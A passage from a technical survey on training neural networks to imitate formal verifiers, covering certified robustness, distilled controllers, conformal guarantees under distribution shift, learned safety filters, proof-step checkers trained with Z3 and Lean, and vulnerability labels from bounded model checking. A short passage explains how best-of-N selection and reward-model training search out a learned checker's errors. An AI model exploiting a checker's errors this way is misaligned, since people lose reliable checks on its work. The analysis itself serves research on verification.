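The students' certificates come from training the students on their own bounds and verifying them afterwards. The teacher mainly contributes better internal features. De Palma got worse students from teachers trained only on unaltered images, so the teacher's resistance to attacks still matters.

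Even a successful student has certificates only for images that someone has run through the verifier. A user cannot tell from a certified accuracy of 64.4% whether the student is robust on the next photo. Finding out requires another run of the verifier, which De Palma notes is too slow for real-time use.

### Distilling a controller that is easier to verify

One proof can cover every run of a controller from a set of starting states, so the verifier doesn't have to run while the controller is in use. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues used distillation to make such a proof possible. Their teacher, which steered a simulated car around an obstacle to a target area, learned from 1.3 million examples that a reachability solver labelled with the best steering command.

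The teacher worked in simulation, but the verification tool ReachNN could not prove it safe. ReachNN computes an outer estimate of the positions the car can reach, and the estimate widens quickly if the network's output can change quickly. The teacher's Lipschitz constant, which bounds this rate of change, was 244.3. After 13 hours, the estimate had spread into the obstacles at the 15th of 40 steps.

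Fan and colleagues then trained students of the same size to match the teacher's steering and have a smaller Lipschitz constant. When the training steps for these two aims pointed in similar directions, the algorithm took a step between them. When they conflicted, it prioritized one aim and removed the part of that aim's step that worked directly against the other.

| Controller's Lipschitz constant | Result from ReachNN | Time |
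|---|---|---|
| 244.3 (teacher) | No proof, stopped at step 15 | 13 hours |
| 100.0 (student) | No proof, stopped at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| 13.1 (student) | Proved for all 40 steps | 1.3 hours |

The proof applies only to the student with the constant of 13.1, so the car has to use that student. As with any re-verification, the proof doesn't use $\delta$, and this student turns more slowly than the teacher and passes closer to the obstacle. A small constant doesn't guarantee that a tool will find a proof. Another tool, Verisig, found none for a similar student with a constant of 17.1.

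### From a verified student back to its teacher

Engineers sometimes want to keep using the large network, for instance because it steers directly from camera images. A small student can still help, because a bound on the difference between the two networks also allows a guarantee for the student to be extended to the large network. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) describes a method that approximates a large controller with several small ones, which use physical quantities such as position instead of images. A verifier computes where the small controllers can take the system. Conformal prediction then bounds how far the large controller's actions or paths differ from theirs, and the method widens the computed region by that amount.

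Suppose the verifier proves that a small controller always stays at least 50 cm away from an obstacle. If the large controller's path stays within 30 cm of the small one's in at least 95% of runs, the large controller stays at least 20 cm away in those runs. The 95% figure has to come from test runs of the large controller under the conditions in which it will operate, so the result is statistical even though the 50 cm bound is proved.

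Robustness is harder to carry back from student to teacher. *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (Indri, Blohm and colleagues, 2024) proposes distilling a large classifier into a small one with gradient matching, verifying the small one, and inferring a guarantee for the large one. The guarantee would be statistical (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), and the paper derives how many samples the distillation needs for it. It assumes that a verifier can prove the student *globally* robust, meaning across the whole input space and not just around particular test images.

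Agreement on random inputs would not be enough for this inference. Suppose the student is robust and the teacher agrees with it on 99.9% of random images. If somebody changes an image at random, and the networks also disagree on 0.1% of the changed images, the teacher's answer changes in at most 0.2% of cases. But an attacker can search for the images on which the networks disagree. A guarantee against attackers therefore needs a bound on the difference between the networks throughout the neighbourhood of most images, which is why gradient matching matters here. Gradient matching also runs into the problem from the 2021 theorem, because gradients that match at the samples can differ between samples.

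In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025), four of the same researchers later described a method that does not need a student. The method draws random inputs and uses a separate tool to check whether the large classifier is robust around each one. The required number of inputs does not depend on the input's dimension, the number of classes or how the classifier learned. Each check covers a whole neighbourhood, so it leaves no unchecked points there for an attacker to exploit. But the tool has to give reliable answers for the large network itself, and verifiers could prove almost nothing about the CIFAR-10 teachers that had trained on attacked images.

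## Whether the guarantee holds on inputs unlike the training inputs

A distribution shift occurs when, for example, a robot moves to a new building or a checker that learned from short proofs has to grade long ones. Such a shift affects a statistical guarantee but not a proof that covers every state in $X$, as long as the robot stays in $X$.

### How much a shift can add to the failure rate

The *total variation distance* $d$ between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any single event:

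$$d=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which the student fails, $P$ the test distribution and $Q$ the distribution in use. If the test shows that $P(A)\le\varepsilon$, then

$$Q(A)\ \le\ \varepsilon+d.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $d=0.05$, the bound on the failure rate rises to 0.051.

Suppose a robot controlled by the student passes its test in one warehouse and moves to another, where 5% of the states are of a kind that the test never included and the rest are as before. The distance between the two distributions of states is then 0.05. If the student fails in all of the new states, its failure rate is $0.95\times0.001+0.05=0.05095$, just under the bound of 0.051. If it fails no more often in the new states than in the old ones, the rate stays at 0.001. More testing in the first warehouse would not show which case holds. Ten times as many samples would lower $\varepsilon$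 from 0.001 to 0.0001, but would lower the bound only to 0.0501.

If no kind of state is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $c\,\varepsilon$, or 0.01 for $c=10$. But if one kind of state makes up one in a million test samples and one in ten states in use, $c$ is at least 100,000 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 1.

Engineers rarely know $c$ or $d$. For camera images, $d$ can also be far too pessimistic. A slightly brighter lamp may change every image, so that no test image recurs. Then $d$ is 1, even if the student's verdict on each scene stays the same.

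### Why a safety filter creates its own shift

A safety filter's verdict matters most at the edge of the safe set, which is also where small errors can change it. If the braking vehicle's student is off by at most 0.2, it can give a wrong verdict only within 20 cm of the braking curve. About 2% of the evenly spread test states are that close. A robot in a crowded corridor might spend 30% of its time that close to the edge, so the share of states in which it can be wrong would be fifteen times as high. A planner that looks for the fastest route could increase that share further, because fast routes tend to pass close to obstacles.

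The filter's interventions also steer the robot into recovery manoeuvres that ordinary driving data may not contain. Cao and Bansal (2026) note in *When World Models Lie* that this can break the exchangeability between calibration runs and deployment runs that their theorem assumes.

### Safety filters inside learned world models

A reachability solver needs equations of motion, and nobody has these for a robot arm that pulls blocks out of a tower. Researchers therefore train a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the *latent state*) and predicts how an action will change it. They use a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to mark failures in the predicted runs, and they train a value function on those runs with a version of the reachability equation. The resulting filter looks like one from a reachability solver, but nobody has proved that the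 world model or the failure labels are correct.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a learned safety filter can fail on inputs unlike its training inputs. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden rectangle. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside. A value function that learns from such predictions will rate driving into the rectangle as safe.

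Their remedy, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that all predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a bell curve. If the curves are wide but similar, the outcome is random in a familiar way, and if they lie far apart, the networks have seen too little data. UNISafe measures only this second kind of uncertainty, $u$, and treats a state as a failure when $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. In place of the classifier's margin $\ell$, the value function uses

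$$\min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

with a positive constant $\kappa$. The filter therefore steers away from unfamiliar situations in advance, just as it steers away from known failures.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. They trained the world model on 3,000 runs and tested each filter from 1,000 random starts.

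| Filter | Failed runs | Unfinished runs | Actions the filter replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without the uncertainty limit | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With the uncertainty limit (UNISafe) | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. A variant that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty failed in 18% of runs and left 28% unfinished. The researchers also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter without the limit.

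In a test with the simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using runs like those in the training data. The resulting guarantee is that similar runs will rarely exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms but does not bound how many dangerous, unfamiliar states go undetected.

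An ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast, so the physics the model had learned was wrong there. The networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle while using UNISafe.

Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. It then uses the lowest value among all latent states within a certain distance of the new prediction. This distance grows with the recent errors, which makes the filter more cautious. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

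Cao and Bansal also had a simulated arm place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled because too many states counted as unfamiliar. Their own filter completed more runs. They then replayed failed and successful attempts in 480 runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many of the failed attempts as the next-best filter. However, the method can react only after it detects an error, and Cao and Bansal say that it provides no formal safety guarantee.

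*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a robust filter that accounts for adverse outcomes in advance. When a robot handled a spatula, a filter trained on average outcomes worked with only some of the spatula's surfaces. When the researchers stuck tape to the spatula, the robust filter succeeded more often, but each controller had only 20 trials.

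### What the average miss rate hides

Caution has a downside even when the inputs are familiar. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this downside in a simulated maze with one randomly placed block, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. The ball's position and speed come from sensors, but the block can be detected only in the camera images. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

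The researchers built three filters and calibrated each to accept about 2% of all hazards. The filters differed in the network that turned the images into a latent state.

| Network that supplies the latent state | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels added to its training | 32% | 12% | 32% |
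| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block.

The ordinary world model's latent state contained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on this latent state gave both scenes the same verdict in every pair. A filter that can't distinguish safe scenes from hazardous ones can reject the hazardous actions only by rejecting the safe ones too.

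All three filters met the 2% target because walls caused most of the hazards. But if every hazard at a new site were a block, the ordinary world model's filter would miss about 15% of them, more than seven times the target, even though it had been calibrated correctly.

The target also applies only to the random actions in the recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's actions for future work. When they ran the planner with the filter on the separate network, 6% of the runs ended in a collision with a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two. These are rates per run, so they don't contradict the 2% limit per hazard, but they show that the limit is a poor guide to the safety of a whole run.

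### Giving more weight to relevant data

If engineers know how the inputs have changed, they can correct the calibration. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) discusses a 2019 method by Tibshirani and others that weights each calibration example by how common its input is in use relative to the calibration data. This restores the guarantee if engineers know these ratios at least approximately and the correct answer for each input stays the same. A wet floor violates the second condition for a braking vehicle, because it changes the correct answer for the same distance and speed.

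Barber and colleagues developed a method for unknown shifts. It uses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that engineers fix in advance, typically giving more weight to recent examples. The conformal guarantee then loses at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with example $i$ and the new example swapped. For independent examples, $d_i$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two examples. A sharper version compares only the predictor's errors instead of the raw data, so a brighter lamp that leaves the errors unchanged costs nothing. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% target for a long period, while the weighted ones stayed close to it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, gives the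 same theorem and likewise suggests weighting recent data more heavily.

Forgetting old data faster limits the error that distribution shift can add, but it also reduces the data's total weight. Suppose the distribution shifts by 0.001 at each time step, and the weights are multiplied by $\rho$ for each step into the past. An error rate of 5% can rise to 24.8% with $\rho=0.99$, but only to 9.8% with $\rho=0.96$. With $\rho=0.9$, the added error would be smaller still, but the total weight is too small to support a finite 95% interval.

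*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) used such weights on a 38-gram drone that learned the effect of wind in flight. Its safety condition allows for the worst wind force in the conformal interval. The paper states the interval's coverage without the loss term from Barber and colleagues' theorem, although that term matters when the wind changes. One of the paper's two ways of computing the interval also requires limits on how quickly the unknown force and the drone's path can change. The target coverage in the simulations was only 60%, which is a weak guarantee, though it may be reasonable for a controller that has other safety margins.

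### Adjusting the threshold during use

*Adaptive conformal inference* needs no assumptions about how the data change. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate, and let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the latest interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. After each step, the method updates its working error rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it slightly. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

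$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

The interval is infinite and always contains the true value when $\alpha_t$ is zero or below, and it is empty and never contains the true value when $\alpha_t$ is one or above. Therefore $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, and the last term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

This argument does not depend on the predictor's quality, so even a useless predictor satisfies the theorem. For a 5% error rate, it could repeatedly give 19 infinite intervals followed by an empty one. The intervals may also miss the true value at the most dangerous moments. The result is still useful for a good predictor whose errors grow gradually, because the intervals widen with them.

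*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a learned filter that switches to a backup controller when the student's predicted value is too low. The method, ACoFi, compares each prediction with a value it computes one step later, and raises the switching threshold after an overestimate. In simulations, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

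ACoFi's guarantee bounds the long-run share of all steps in which the ordinary controller's action leads to a learned value below the safety margin. If the ordinary controller acts in only a tenth of the steps, a 5% limit allows violations in half of those. The bound also refers to the learned value, which may be wrong, so Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the learned value rose as the car sped towards the obstacle, so ACoFi recorded no overestimate for several steps and left its threshold unchanged, and the car crashed.

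Comparing predictions with new images avoids this problem, but the guarantee remains loose. Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the distance that the filter allows for. With their settings for the real arm, and a run of 100 steps (about seven seconds), the limit is

$$0.2+0.25+\frac{0.85}{0.05\times100}=0.62,$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The error may thus be larger than the filter assumes in 62% of the steps. The good results on the arm are evidence for the method, but they don't come from this theorem.

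### Training checkers of reasoning with proof tools

Some students are trained on formal logic and then used on ordinary English, which is a much larger shift. A *process reward model* is a network that scores each written step of a language model's solution as correct or incorrect. Human labels for these steps are expensive, and experts often disagree about them. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FoVer, a method that takes the labels from formal verification tools instead.

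In FoVer, a language model writes solutions in a formal notation. Z3, an SMT solver, then checks the steps in solutions to logic problems, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks proofs about mathematical word problems. Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and one step infers C from B and "A implies B". Z3 searches for a case where the statements the step uses are true but its conclusion is false. It finds one, where B is true and C is false, and labels the step incorrect. C follows from the three premises, but this step left out "B implies C".

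Kamoi and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 40,000 labelled steps to classify steps as correct or incorrect. They then tested the models on maths solutions in ordinary language. The probability that a correct step scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

The tests also included tasks that no formal tool can check directly, such as deciding whether one English sentence follows from another. The trained models again did better than the untrained ones, and about as well as existing process reward models with much more expensive labels, even though they had been trained only on formal logic and formal proofs.

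In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used training data closer to the intended use. A Claude model wrote proofs in English and paired each sentence with a formal step for Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted the step. The researchers labelled every sentence before the first rejected step as correct and the rest as incorrect. Because Lean can also reject a step for a notation mistake, they used a second model call to try to distinguish these failures from mathematical errors, based on the error message. The dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

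The "correct" labels are more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. In a blind check of 99 proofs from the unfiltered data, another Claude model disputed one of the 52 that the method had labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that mostly concerned notation, but in the two largest types that remained, the model still considered 13 of 30 rejected steps valid. Some mislabelling of this kind was likely, because a sound checker can reject correct steps. Whether Lean accepts or rejects a formal step, the link between that step and the English sentence depends on a language model's judgement.

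The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on this dataset and, for comparison, on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for short maths solutions.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out LeanPRM proofs, every step labelled correctly | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify, difficult open-ended proofs | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| IMO-GradingBench, olympiad proofs | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
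| PRMBench, location of the first error | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% |
| ProcessBench, short maths solutions | 74.3% | 83.0% | 74.9% |

(The rows use different measures of accuracy, so only the figures within a row are comparable.)

Each student did best on inputs like those in its own training. Training on LeanPRM helped a lot with long proofs but hardly at all on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble PRM800K. Part of the difference comes from the specification, because ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while LeanPRM's labels are stricter. Four general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached 81% to 85% on the olympiad proofs without any such training.

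These students gain accuracy from Z3 or Lean, but not a guarantee. Lean never accepts an invalid formal step, but the student's only input is the English sentence, and it can accept a wrong one. Neither study includes a theorem that bounds how often this happens.

### A theorem that cannot supply the missing guarantee

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, tried to provide such a theorem for models trained with FoVer. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a trained model's error by its training error plus a penalty for how far training moved it from a starting distribution over models. Their bound has the form

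$$\text{error in use}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\Delta+D\,(1+2L)+\text{complexity terms}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rate of wrong labels, $L$ limits how quickly the student's score can change, and $D$ is the total variation distance between the formal training steps and the steps in use.

English sentences never appear among the Isabelle proofs, so $D$ is 1 when measured on the raw text. The bound then exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Measuring $D$ on a simpler description of the steps would still require a representative sample of future questions, which nobody has for open-ended use.

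The paper's reported numbers don't fit its theorem either. As $D$ rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the theorem adds at least 0.25 to the bound, but the reported bound rises by only 0.084. At $D=0.30$ it is 0.252, less than $D$ alone. The shift between formal and informal tasks is the main obstacle, as the theorem implies, but the theorem can't explain why the students do well despite it.

### When few steps are correct

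Even a student whose error rates stay the same on new inputs can become much less reliable. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct steps and 2% of wrong ones. If a share $p$ of all steps is correct, the share of wrong steps among those it accepts is

$$\frac{0.02\,(1-p)}{0.95\,p+0.02\,(1-p)}.$$

When half the steps are correct, as in FoVer's training data, about 2% of the accepted steps are wrong. That share rises to 16% when a tenth of the steps are correct, and to 68% when a hundredth are. The checker is the same in all three cases, but it accepts more wrong steps because more of the steps it checks are wrong.

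When only 1% of steps are correct, a checker can accept no more than about one in 2,000 wrong steps to keep wrong steps below 5% of those it accepts. A sound checker accepts no wrong steps, so it avoids this problem however rare correct steps are. Users who replace Lean with a student lose that protection, and the loss is greatest on the hardest problems, where correct steps are rarest.

Only about 30% of the olympiad proofs are correct, but the model trained on PRM800K accepted about 79% of them. At least 62% of the proofs it accepted must have been wrong.

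### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers often generate many answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score. This can select good answers, but it can also select wrong answers that the checker scores highly. Suppose a problem is too hard for the language model, so all its answers are wrong, and the checker has a 2% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one wrong answer is 28% with 16 answers and 87% with 100.

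This effect has a simple bound. If a single random answer is both wrong and accepted with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the answer chosen from $N$ is wrong and accepted with probability at most $N\varepsilon$, because this can happen only if at least one of the $N$ answers is wrong and accepted. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 1.6% with 16 answers and 100% with 1,000. The same applies to a planner that tries thousands of action sequences until a learned safety filter accepts one.

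Measured gains from selecting proofs with a checker are small. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sampled up to 16 proofs of the same olympiad problem and picked one at random from those a checker accepted. With 16 proofs, random choice without a checker picked a correct proof 32.4% of the time, compared with 33.2% using a checker trained on PRM800K and 35.9% using one trained on LeanPRM. The LeanPRM checker's lead stopped growing after eight proofs, but with only 30 problems, this could be chance.

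FoVer's students showed a similar pattern when they chose the highest-scoring of seven solutions. Training improved their ranking of individual maths steps by about ten percentage points, but the share of maths problems for which they chose a correct solution rose by only 1.7 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen. Both models' gains in that share are statistically significant, but on the hardest of the four maths benchmarks, a set of US competition problems, Qwen's share fell from 12.4% to 12.0%.

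Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using such checkers as reward models to train better provers. Training would reward whatever the checker accepts over many thousands of proofs, which would search for its errors far more intensively than picking one proof out of 16. Adding a second learned checker would help only if it made different mistakes. On the 200 held-out LeanPRM proofs, all four general-purpose models disagreed with the reference labels on the same 26. Some of those reference labels may be wrong, but where they are right, a vote among the four models would not have caught the error.

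## Whether the verifier's model matches the system in use

A network trained on a verifier's verdicts inherits the verifier's assumptions, even if it copies every verdict perfectly. If the verifier analysed the wrong system or the wrong property, the network's verdicts can be dangerous.

Suppose engineers compute the braking vehicle's values for brakes that slow it at 2 m/s², but worn tyres have lowered the real figure to 1.6. At 4.5 m from the wall and 4 m/s, the exact value under the engineers' model is $4.5-4^2/4=+0.5$, and a perfect student outputs +0.5 as well. But the vehicle now needs 5 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall at

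$$\sqrt{4^2-2\cdot1.6\cdot4.5}=\sqrt{1.6}\approx1.3\text{ m/s}.$$

A filter that acts only when the value reaches zero starts braking at 4 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

Verifying the student again would not reveal the problem, because the verifier would assume the same braking rate of 2 m/s² and find no counterexample. A million simulated runs at that braking rate would also all end safely. Engineers would have to test the real vehicle, or compare its motion with the model's predictions while it drives. A less accurate student might do better. If its output were 1 too low at this speed, the vehicle would start braking at 5 m and stop just in time.

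Engineers who expect worn tyres can compute the labels for a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² instead. This lowers the value by $v^2/16$, which is 1 m at 4 m/s and 4 m at 8 m/s. Subtracting a constant from the old values would be clumsier, since it would have to be 4 m to cover the highest speed. With the new labels, a vehicle with good tyres starts braking earlier than it needs to. A vehicle would still hit the wall on ice, where it might slow at only 1 m/s².

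### Moving a certificate from a simple model to a complicated machine

Engineers often use a model they know is wrong. For example, a drone's full equations are awkward to work with, so they design a barrier function for a point that can accelerate in any direction, and then want to use it on the drone. In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this that subtracts a margin for the difference between the two systems.

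Their method compares a state $x_1$ of the simple model with a state $x_2$ of the real machine. A *simulation function* $S(x_1,x_2)$ measures how far apart the two are, and a fixed rule makes the simple model follow the machine so that $S$ shrinks over time. For each state of the machine, let $\Pi(x_2)$ be the simple state with the smallest $S$. If $b_1$ is the barrier function for the simple model, the transferred one is

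$$b_2(x_2)=b_1(\Pi(x_2))-\varphi\big(S(\Pi(x_2),x_2)\big).$$

The margin $\varphi$ grows with the remaining gap between the machine and its closest simple counterpart. To find out how fast it must grow, let $\alpha_b$ be the rate at which $b_1$ may fall and $\alpha_S$ the rate at which the gap closes. The last quantity, $r$, is a bound on how much the difference between the two motions can pull the barrier value down. The margin is large enough if

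$$\varphi'(s)\,\alpha_S(s)\ \ge\ \alpha_b(\varphi(s))+r(s)\quad\text{for every } s\ge0.$$

For example, suppose the gap $s$ closes at a rate of $3s$ per second, the barrier may fall at a rate of at most its own value per second, and $r(s)=0.4s$. Then $\varphi(s)=0.2s$ is just large enough, because $0.2\cdot3=0.2+0.4$. If the gap closed at a rate of only $s$ per second, the same proportional rate allowed for the barrier, no margin proportional to $s$ would work.

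The engineers need to know $r$ in advance, so the method cannot protect a vehicle on a floor that nobody has measured. The proof also has a gap, because a barrier function guarantees that *some* control satisfies the barrier condition in each state, but the proof assumes that *every* control does. In the braking example, the model and the real vehicle have the same two state variables, so each real state has an exact counterpart and $S$ is zero. If the rule passes the vehicle's actual braking on to the model, their motions agree as well, so the margin is zero and the transferred barrier function is the original one. At 4 m and 4 m/s, that function requires braking at 2 m/s², but the worn tyres allow only 1.6 m/s². The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that the real machine can carry out the control that the certificate relies on.

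The paper's one experiment, a simulated quadrotor flying between spheres, does not test the margin. The simple model is a point with the quadrotor's position and velocity, so here too every state has an exact counterpart and the margin is always zero. The quadrotor avoided all the obstacles, with extra clearance because the researchers had enlarged the spheres beforehand. Simulation functions are hard to derive by hand, so Bousias and colleagues suggest learning them from data, but a learned function would have approximation errors of its own.

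### A race car with less grip than its model

A certificate for the wrong model can be worse than no certificate. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) simulated a small race car on a track 50 m long and 4 m wide with obstacles. The car had six state variables, tyres that could slide, and delays in its motor and steering. One safety filter used a barrier function written by hand for a simpler vehicle without these effects, and the other used a network that had learned the car's motion from data.

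The learned filter's barrier function is also a neural network trained on safety verdicts. To label a state, the researchers simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres, such as braking hard while swerving left, using the learned model of the car. The state counted as safe if at least one manoeuvre kept the car clear for 1.5 seconds. They then trained the barrier network on these labels and raised its threshold until it accepted none of the unsafe states in a separate test set.

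The table shows how many of 200 runs ended in a collision or off the track.

| Target speed | Planner alone | Planner with filter for the simpler vehicle | Planner with learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | 1 | 58 | 0 |
| 4.0 m/s | 12 | 70 | 0 |

The planner was fairly safe by itself, but adding the filter for the simpler vehicle made about a third of the runs unsafe. A filter overrides the planner, so a filter with the wrong model can replace good commands with bad ones.

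The learned filter's model closely matched the simulated car in these runs. To test a mismatch, Vamsi and colleagues lowered the tyres' friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.85 and then to 0.70, without retraining anything. At 0.85, the car was unsafe on 3 of 16 layouts and reached the goal on 10 with the planner alone, compared with none and 13 when the filter was added. At 0.70, it was unsafe on 7 layouts and reached the goal on 6 with the planner alone, compared with 1 and 11 with the filter.

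So a filter with a somewhat wrong model can still help, but with only sixteen layouts, even the larger difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The theory doesn't guarantee the result either. The filter always stays within the motor and steering limits, but it may violate the learned barrier condition, at a penalty, when it cannot satisfy it. Such violations rose from 0.16% of control steps at normal friction to 1.4% and 1.0%.

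A built-in safety margin may explain part of the success. The filter is designed to limit sideways acceleration to 80% of the assumed grip. This limit is within the real grip at a friction coefficient of 0.85 but slightly above it at 0.70.

The paper also includes a theorem that bounds how far the filter's command can be from the one it would give with perfect models. One term in the bound grows with $1/\sigma^4$, where $\sigma$ measures how strongly the controls can influence the barrier value. If that influence halves, the same modelling error can contribute sixteen times as much to the bound. Something like this happened at 6 m/s, when the front tyres lost grip and the filter steered the car into the wall. The theorem covers only a simplified filter with a single constraint, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real car.

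### A label that lost its condition

Labels for computer code can have hidden conditions too. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, had GPT-3.5-turbo write 112,000 small C programs and labelled them with ESBMC, a *bounded* model checker. Such a tool looks for failures within a program's first $k$ steps. It gives an SMT solver a formula that can be true only if some run starts in a permitted state, follows the program at every step, and violates the checked property in at least one of its first $k$ states. If the solver finds such a run, the program has a real flaw, but if none exists, the program may still fail later.

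Tihanyi and colleagues let ESBMC follow each loop for only one pass and gave it 30 seconds per program. If a program has room for five numbers and a loop writes ten, one per pass, the sixth pass writes outside the reserved memory, and a one-pass check misses it. ESBMC found vulnerabilities in 57,389 of the 106,139 programs it processed, or 54%. The rest either passed this limited check or ran out of time. To prevent misunderstandings, the researchers labelled programs that passed "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k".

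Several of the same researchers then trained a faster student model on the dataset, since ESBMC can take more than seven hours on a program of about ten lines if it contains long nested loops. *SecureFalcon* (Ferrag, Battah and colleagues, 2023) describes the student, a language model with 121 million parameters that classifies a program almost instantly. Its verdict is either "VULNERABLE" or "NOT VULNERABLE" and no longer includes the words "up to bound k".

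SecureFalcon agreed with 94% of ESBMC's labels in its test. It missed 483 of the 15,533 samples labeled vulnerable (3%) and raised false alarms on 740 of the 4,528 other samples (16%). ESBMC had labeled 11% of the 4,271 samples that SecureFalcon called not vulnerable as vulnerable, in a test where most samples had that label.

Even these figures are probably too good. The dataset lists a program once for each vulnerability in it. The cleaned training and test sets together contained 70,907 vulnerable samples, but the dataset has only 57,389 vulnerable programs. Many test programs must therefore also have been in the training set, unless one of the sets still contained many duplicates. That overlap would also help explain why SecureFalcon did so much worse on programs without a known vulnerability, which the dataset lists only once.

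The test does not detect errors that the student model shares with its training labels. If SecureFalcon labels the program with the ten numbers "NOT VULNERABLE", its output matches the result of a one-pass check, so the error is counted as correct.

A new version of the dataset gives an idea of how common such cases are. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the old setting could give "a false impression" of safety, and the new setting removes the limit on loops. It uses *k-induction*, which can prove a program correct for all its runs (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC*). The checker shows that no run fails in its first $k$ steps, and that any $k$ steps without a failure lead to another step without one. Together, these cover runs of any length.

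To choose the settings, the researchers tried different ones on the same 1,000 programs. With one iteration of each loop and up to 1,000 seconds, ESBMC found 428 vulnerable programs and passed 538. With k-induction and only 300 seconds, it found 491 and passed 471. At least 67 of the 538 programs that passed the first check, or one in eight, did not pass the stricter second one. Raising the number of iterations doesn't solve the problem if ESBMC has too little time. With ten iterations and one second, it failed to finish on 684 programs.

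The final version has about 310,000 programs from nine language models, and ESBMC had up to 500 seconds for each. It found vulnerabilities in 62% and proved 8% free of the flaws it checks for. It ran out of time on 27%, and the remaining 3% caused errors. Among programs by GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the first dataset, 65% were vulnerable and 7% passed. Some of the increase from 54% may come from an added check for memory leaks.

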